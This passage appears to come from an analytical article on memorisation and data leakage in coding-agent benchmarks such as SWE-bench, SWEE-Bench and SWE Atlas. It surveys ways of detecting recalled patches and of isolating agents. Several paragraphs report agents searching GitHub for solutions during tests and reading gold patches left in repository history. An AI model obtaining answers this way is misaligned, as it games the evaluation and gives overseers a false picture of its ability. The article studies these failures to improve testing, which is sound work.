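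But these projects are obscure only by comparison. The researchers started from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages, all with at least 100,000 downloads a month. Most of them are probably in a model's training data, since datasets such as StarCoder2's include code from all over GitHub. Choosing a less popular project mainly reduces the number of copies, tutorials and forum answers in that data.

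The scores don't show that popularity made much difference. These are the success rates for AutoCodeRover, a scaffold for fixing issues, with three models from 2024:

| Model | SWEE-Bench (less popular) | SWE-bench (popular) | SWA-Bench (applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.9% | 13.6% | 10.8% |

However, the projects also differ in other ways. An average SWEE-Bench codebase has about 15,000 lines, compared with 321,000 in SWE-bench, which makes the faulty file easier to find. But the average SWEE-Bench fix changes 170 lines instead of 41. These differences in difficulty could hide an advantage from memory on SWE-bench.

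The researchers also compared tasks from before and after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the older tasks and 7.2% of the newer ones on SWA-Bench, but 15.4% and 15.2% on SWEE-Bench. They suggest that the less popular projects in SWEE-Bench are less prone to leakage. That is plausible, but the drop on SWA-Bench was the only statistically significant one among six comparisons. If memory had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result.

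Smaller projects can be less suitable for testing. Vergopoulos and colleagues observe that popular projects tend to have more consistent file structures, better documentation and clearer issues. Their software installed and tested only 514 of the 2,377 projects that had a suitable pull request. It rejected any set-up in which fewer than 95% of the project's tests passed, so the remaining projects are probably tidier than typical little-known software. Still, an average SWEE-Bench task has 38 tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards, compared with 13.5 in SWE-bench, though the tests aren't necessarily better.

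A weak test suite is a bigger problem for rebuild-from-scratch tasks than for tasks that need only one fix, because the tests have to cover the whole program. A benchmark maker who picks an obscure project may have to write many of these tests, as well as a brief that makes up for missing documentation.

### Removing tasks that a model seems to remember

A tester can also run the benchmark without trying to prevent recall, then remove the tasks whose answers look memorised. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every generated patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation. The model looked for signs such as distinctive comments and identical code where a programmer had other reasonable choices, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program checked for copied comments.

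Anthropic removed a task if any compared model made an attempt that looked memorised. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of tasks in each of three benchmarks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, so memorisation that this screening could detect explains little of the improvement between the two models.

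That conclusion applies only to the gap between the two models' scores. Both models may have used knowledge of Django that never appeared as copied text, such as where a function is located. If this raised both scores equally, the gap would stay the same.

The filter can also lower a score when no memory is involved, because a patch that closely matches the gold patch is usually correct. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks without remembering any of them, and the filter removes ten of the tasks it solved. Its score falls from 80% to 77.8% (70 of 90). BenchChecker avoids this bias by flagging tasks based on the project's history instead of the model's answers.

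Anthropic published less detail for its next release, Claude Opus 4.7. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE Atlas* that the company left flagged tasks out of the model's main scores. But in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says only that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when those tasks are excluded. ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without identifying the flagged tasks. Without that list, nobody else can calculate the filtered score or apply the same filter to a rival model.

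#### Comparing patches line by line

Scale AI's benchmark SWE Atlas includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Experts wrote new task descriptions, but the gold patches come from real pull requests and may be in training data. To check for memorisation, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines added by each successful patch with those added by the gold patch. They used the same similarity measure *J* as Zhou and colleagues, but applied it to whole lines.

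The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret this as sharing a third to a half of the added lines, but the true share is higher. If two patches add the same number of distinct lines, the share that they have in common is

shared lines = 2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*)

This gives about 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. But high overlap isn't necessarily a sign of memorization here, because refactoring often means moving existing lines, and 64% of the tasks specify the new code's interface. On tasks that asked for new tests, where agents had more freedom, average similarity was only 0.08 to 0.11.

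The averages could also hide some memorised answers. A model that reproduced half of its patches exactly and shared almost no lines in the other half would average about 0.5. Raghavendra and colleagues say that the distribution doesn't look like memorisation, but they publish only averages. The similarity also falls to zero if a model reproduces the logic of a patch but renames a variable that appears on every line. Meeus and colleagues avoided this problem by running the code.

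#### Comparing separate sessions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looks for recall by giving a model the same task several times in separate sessions. The idea is that a model will repeat a memorised answer but vary one that it works out. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, and calculated

score = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − σ)

Here *g* is the five answers' average similarity to the gold patch, σ is the standard deviation of that similarity, and *d* measures how much the answers differ from each other. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of memorisation.

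On each of two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit, all five answers were identical and very close to the gold patch, giving scores of 1.0 and 0.956. On the audit's Astropy task, the five answers differed, and the score was 0.509. Song concludes that Opus 4.6 worked out the Astropy fix. This fits the Opus 4.5 transcript, which was only weak evidence of a memorised fix.

But a model can write the same patch repeatedly without having memorized it. Five identical patches score 0.5 before similarity to the gold patch is counted, and a similarity of only 0.2 raises the score to 0.6. Short fixes often leave little room for variation. In one of the two Django tasks, the issue text includes a suggestion to end a pattern with `\Z`, so a model that followed it would write nearly the same line each time.

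The method can also miss recall. Song found that Opus 4.6 gave the apparently memorised answers immediately and explained its reasoning before giving the others. Anthropic describes a case that doesn't fit this pattern, in which a model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end. A model that remembers only the right file or the general design could also write a different patch every time.

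Song reports a perfect separation between memorised and reasoned answers, but this is partly because two tasks changed groups after the experiment. A task the model was suspected of having memorised moved to the reasoned group, and a task chosen for its faulty tests moved to the memorised group. The experiment covered only nine tasks and one model, so the method still needs testing on tasks that researchers know are in or absent from a model's training data.

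### Keeping agents from looking up the original

An agent that can find the source code during the test doesn't need to remember it. Renaming makes the most obvious search less useful. An agent that searches for "MLKit-Py" is more likely to find Google's ML Kit, an unrelated toolkit for phone apps, than scikit-learn. But it could search for a distinctive phrase from the brief, and "Python DataFrame Series" leads to pandas. An agent that recognises scikit-learn can run `pip install scikit-learn` without searching.

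Copies of the fix may already be inside the test environment, where names matter even less. Song mentions a fault in SWE-bench that left later changes in a repository's version history, where agents could read the gold patch. Song deleted these later changes before each session. Installed packages can cause the same problem if they include a later version of the project. Vergopoulos and colleagues blocked the installation of any package version newer than the issue. They did this to recreate the original conditions, but it would also stop an agent from installing a release that contains the fix.

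A date limit isn't enough for a rebuild-from-scratch task, because every release of the source project contains much of the answer. The benchmark maker has to block the package, as Zero2Repo does, along with code-hosting sites and other places that hold copies.

Complete isolation is harder with commercial agents, which have to contact the model's servers. Raghavendra and colleagues allowed internet access because their set-up required it, then searched the agents' logs for attempts to find the solution. They found that agents looked for files on GitHub in four of 210 refactoring runs, all of which failed. Lookups were much more common for most models in ProgramBench's trial with internet access. This may be partly because a refactoring agent already has the project's code, whereas in ProgramBench that code was the answer.

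Checking logs can't undo a lookup. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend turning off internet access in future versions. A less strict option is to route all traffic through a server that allows connections only to the model and approved packages. This makes the work less realistic, since programmers normally read documentation and examples online.

### How the methods fit together

| Method | Exact answer in training | General project knowledge in training | Recognition from the description | Lookup during the test |
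|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased name and description | Remains, but may be harder to recall | Remains, but may be harder to recall | Less likely | Search by name works less well |
| New tasks from old projects | Excluded if newer than the cutoff | Remains | Still possible | Still possible |
| Projects newer than the cutoff | Excluded, apart from copied older code | Mostly excluded | Unlikely | Still possible |
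| Restrictively licensed code | Less likely | Less likely | Still possible | Still possible |
| Private code | Excluded unless it leaks | Mostly excluded | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Little-known public projects | Fewer copies | Less of it | Less likely | Still possible |
| Screening of answers | Removes some affected tasks | Mostly missed | Not tested | May catch copied code |
| Network and package restrictions | Remains | Remains | Still possible | Mostly blocked |

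Recent tasks and network restrictions work especially well together because the fix for a new public issue is usually online before the issue becomes a benchmark task. An agent with internet access could find that fix even if the model never saw it in training. Screening also helps when a developer hasn't published a training cutoff, or when old code may have reappeared in a new commit.

If a benchmark has to use famous projects, renaming and network restrictions work better together than separately. Renaming a project may make an agent less likely to recognise it, and network restrictions stop an agent that does recognise it from downloading it. Neither removes what the model already knows, so the benchmark still needs some unseen projects for comparison.
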